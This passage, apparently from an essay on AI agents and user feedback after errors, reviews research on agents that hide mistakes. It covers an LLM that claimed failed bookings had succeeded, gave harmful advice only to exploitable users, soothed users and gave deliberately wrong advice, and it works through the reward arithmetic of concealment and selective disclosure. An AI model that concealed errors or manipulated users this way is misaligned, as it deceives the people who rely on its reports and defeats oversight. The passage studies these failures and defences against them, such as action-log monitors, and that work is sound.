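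Robots whose preference models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still outperformed blindly obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model of preferences. This advice doesn't apply to a term for fading anger, because that term describes the user's mistakes rather than their preferences, and overestimating it makes an agent less obedient.

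Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only a single order, would have chosen the ordered action. If the model's choice often differs from the order, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and didn't hurt the others' performance in the long run. An email agent would have to repeat the test after an error, since orders given before the error contain no evidence of a priority that the error created.

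### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

An agent can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational user if it has information that the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

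| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent and user do better together if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

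After an error, the agent might know that the developer has repaired the address book when the user doesn't know this. The user's refusals would then be reasonable but out of date. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving every decision to the user. A partial report doesn't guarantee this. In some of their examples, giving the user more information or allowing limited communication made the best agent defer less often.

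### Rewards for hiding mistakes

The weight a developer gives to post-error feedback also affects how much the agent gains by avoiding or concealing mistakes. Suppose the email agent earns 1 point for each approval. If the user sees a mistake, the agent loses 2 points in feedback on the error itself and misses out on six approvals over the next ten requests. If the developer gives post-error feedback a weight of w, the agent's total loss is 2 + 6w points.

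Suppose too that checking the address reduces the error rate from 5 to 1 percent, but the delay loses the agent 0.2 points per email. The check saves 0.04 × (2 + 6w) points per email. At full weight this is 0.32, which exceeds the loss from delay, so checking is worthwhile. At zero weight it is only 0.08, so an agent trained on these rewards would learn to skip the check. The saving equals the loss at a weight of one half.

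Full weight also gives the agent more incentive to hide mistakes. If the user discovers a hidden mistake one time in five and then reacts twice as strongly, hiding it lowers the agent's average penalty by 4.8 points at full weight and 1.2 at zero weight. Discounting therefore reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Penalties based on an independent log of the agent's actions would help with both problems, because they wouldn't depend on what the user notices or how angry the user gets.

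*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how training rewards concealment when people see only part of an agent's work. In one example, an assistant installing software can redirect error messages so that they never appear. If the user takes the absence of messages as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide them. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened determines what the person sees, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't best must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both. After a mistake, an email agent might sacrifice value in this way by sending its user too many reassuring reports.

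The reward an agent gets for hiding a mistake depends on how the user interprets silence. A user who has just caught an error will probably be less inclined to assume that silence means success, so hiding mistakes from them should bring less reward. A developer who discards post-error feedback may therefore lose the judgements of the users who are hardest to fool.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the failure. The model learned to conceal the failure by claiming that the booking had succeeded, carrying on as if it hadn't tried, or talking the user out of the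 trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In another test, with therapy-style conversations, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful advice, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't change. An agent might similarly learn to admit mistakes to users who stay calm and hide them from users who react harshly.

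The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed the situations to make bad feedback likely. The ratings also came within the same short conversation, so they were closer to feedback on the error than to post-error feedback. The experiments show that training can produce concealment when honesty lowers ratings, but they don't show how often real users give lower ratings for honesty.

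More recent work supports using evidence that doesn't come from the user. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor alongside the agent in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and reports any deception it finds, and a separate verifier checks the report. A confirmed report lowers the agent's reward. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the agent's best strategy if the verifier is accurate enough and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deceiving.

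In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26 percent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks and by 39.8 percent at completing shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. An email agent's record of sent messages could serve the same purpose, since it contains the wrong address even if the user doesn't notice.

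### Soothing the user

An agent can also raise its ratings by changing how the user feels about a mistake. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a person's judgements as depending on a mental state that the AI system can alter, which includes emotions and beliefs as well as preferences. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging good habits, and Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content.

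An email agent could similarly talk its user out of a justified worry about confidentiality. Approvals would return to 70 percent, and a model of fading reactions would treat the anger as having passed. The approval data would look the same as if the anger had faded with time.

The paper compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing judgements an AI system should serve, and finds problems with all of them. The table applies four of the eight ways to the email error.

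| Whose judgement counts | Treatment of the refusals | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | They count while the user is upset | The agent gains by soothing the user |
| The user before the error | They don't count | The agent ignores whatever the user learned |
| The user at the end | The user's final opinion decides | The agent can shape that opinion by any means |
| The user in every possible state | The agent acts only if the calm and the upset user would both be at least as well off as with no action | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |

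Discarding post-error feedback resembles the second row, and recency weighting is closer to the third. The last row, the most cautious, would probably rule out sending mail while the user is upset but might still allow the agent to prepare drafts. A similar compromise is for the agent to obey a restriction at once but delay learning from it, although the agent could still try to influence the later review.

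Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, influencing a person lowers the system's reward by 100 points at the first step and raises it by 100 at every later step, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. A system that planned only one or two steps ahead would have no reason to do it. But planning only a few steps ahead favours manipulation that works immediately, such as clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later. Hiding a mistake until the user has rated the work follows the same pattern.

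Training a model to be soothing can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and about 11 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs. Preliminary experiments in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggest that the opposite remedy, making a model resist its user's influence, can also stop it from changing its answer when the user is right. An agent trained to disregard angry users might ignore a correct complaint for the same reason.

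An agent can use a model of the user's reactions to manipulate the user. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that searched 15 sites with a person and advised whether to wear protective gear. When the robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it recommended, it could steer that person as easily as one who always obeyed, so it gave deliberately wrong advice and drove trust down further.

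The manipulation disappeared when the robot assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement. A bonus for advice that turned out to be correct also prevented most of it, except near the end of the mission. But when the robot started with low trust and accurate sensors, and the person really did do the opposite of what it advised, the bonus lowered the average mission score from −768 to −833. Guo and colleagues used no human participants, and few users probably do the opposite of what they are advised. But an agent that models how a user's anger fades could exploit it, for example by saving its riskiest requests until it expects the user to have stopped being careful.

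### Honest calibration and manipulation

Agents and developers still need to be able to correct a user's false beliefs about the agent after an error. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the behaviour people see is representative of what the agent does. They argue that showing people a selective sample of behaviour makes their labels less reliable and undermines their autonomy.

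The overcorrection benchmark shows how much selection can matter. After two failures, the user in that example had a Beta(19,3) belief about the agent's success rate and needed eight correct emails to resume approving. Suppose the agent really gets 80 percent of addresses right and prepares ten drafts, eight of them correct.

| Drafts the user sees | Belief | Estimated success rate | User's decision |
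|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Beta(27,5) | 84% | Refuse |
| Only the eight correct ones | Beta(27,3) | 90% | Approve |

In the second row, the agent has regained its approvals by leaving out two drafts. Every draft shown is real, and the user draws the correct conclusion from what they see. But the true success rate is 80 percent, so each approval has an expected value of 10 × 0.8 − 9 = −1.

A competent robot that made mistakes on purpose to lower its supervisor's expectations would also give a false picture of its abilities. But telling the user that the developer has repaired the address book counts as calibration if the repair works and the agent also reports any remaining faults.

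If approvals contribute to the agent's reward, the agent shouldn't choose which of its work the user sees. The developer can instead pick drafts at random to show the user, from the kind of email the user has been refusing.
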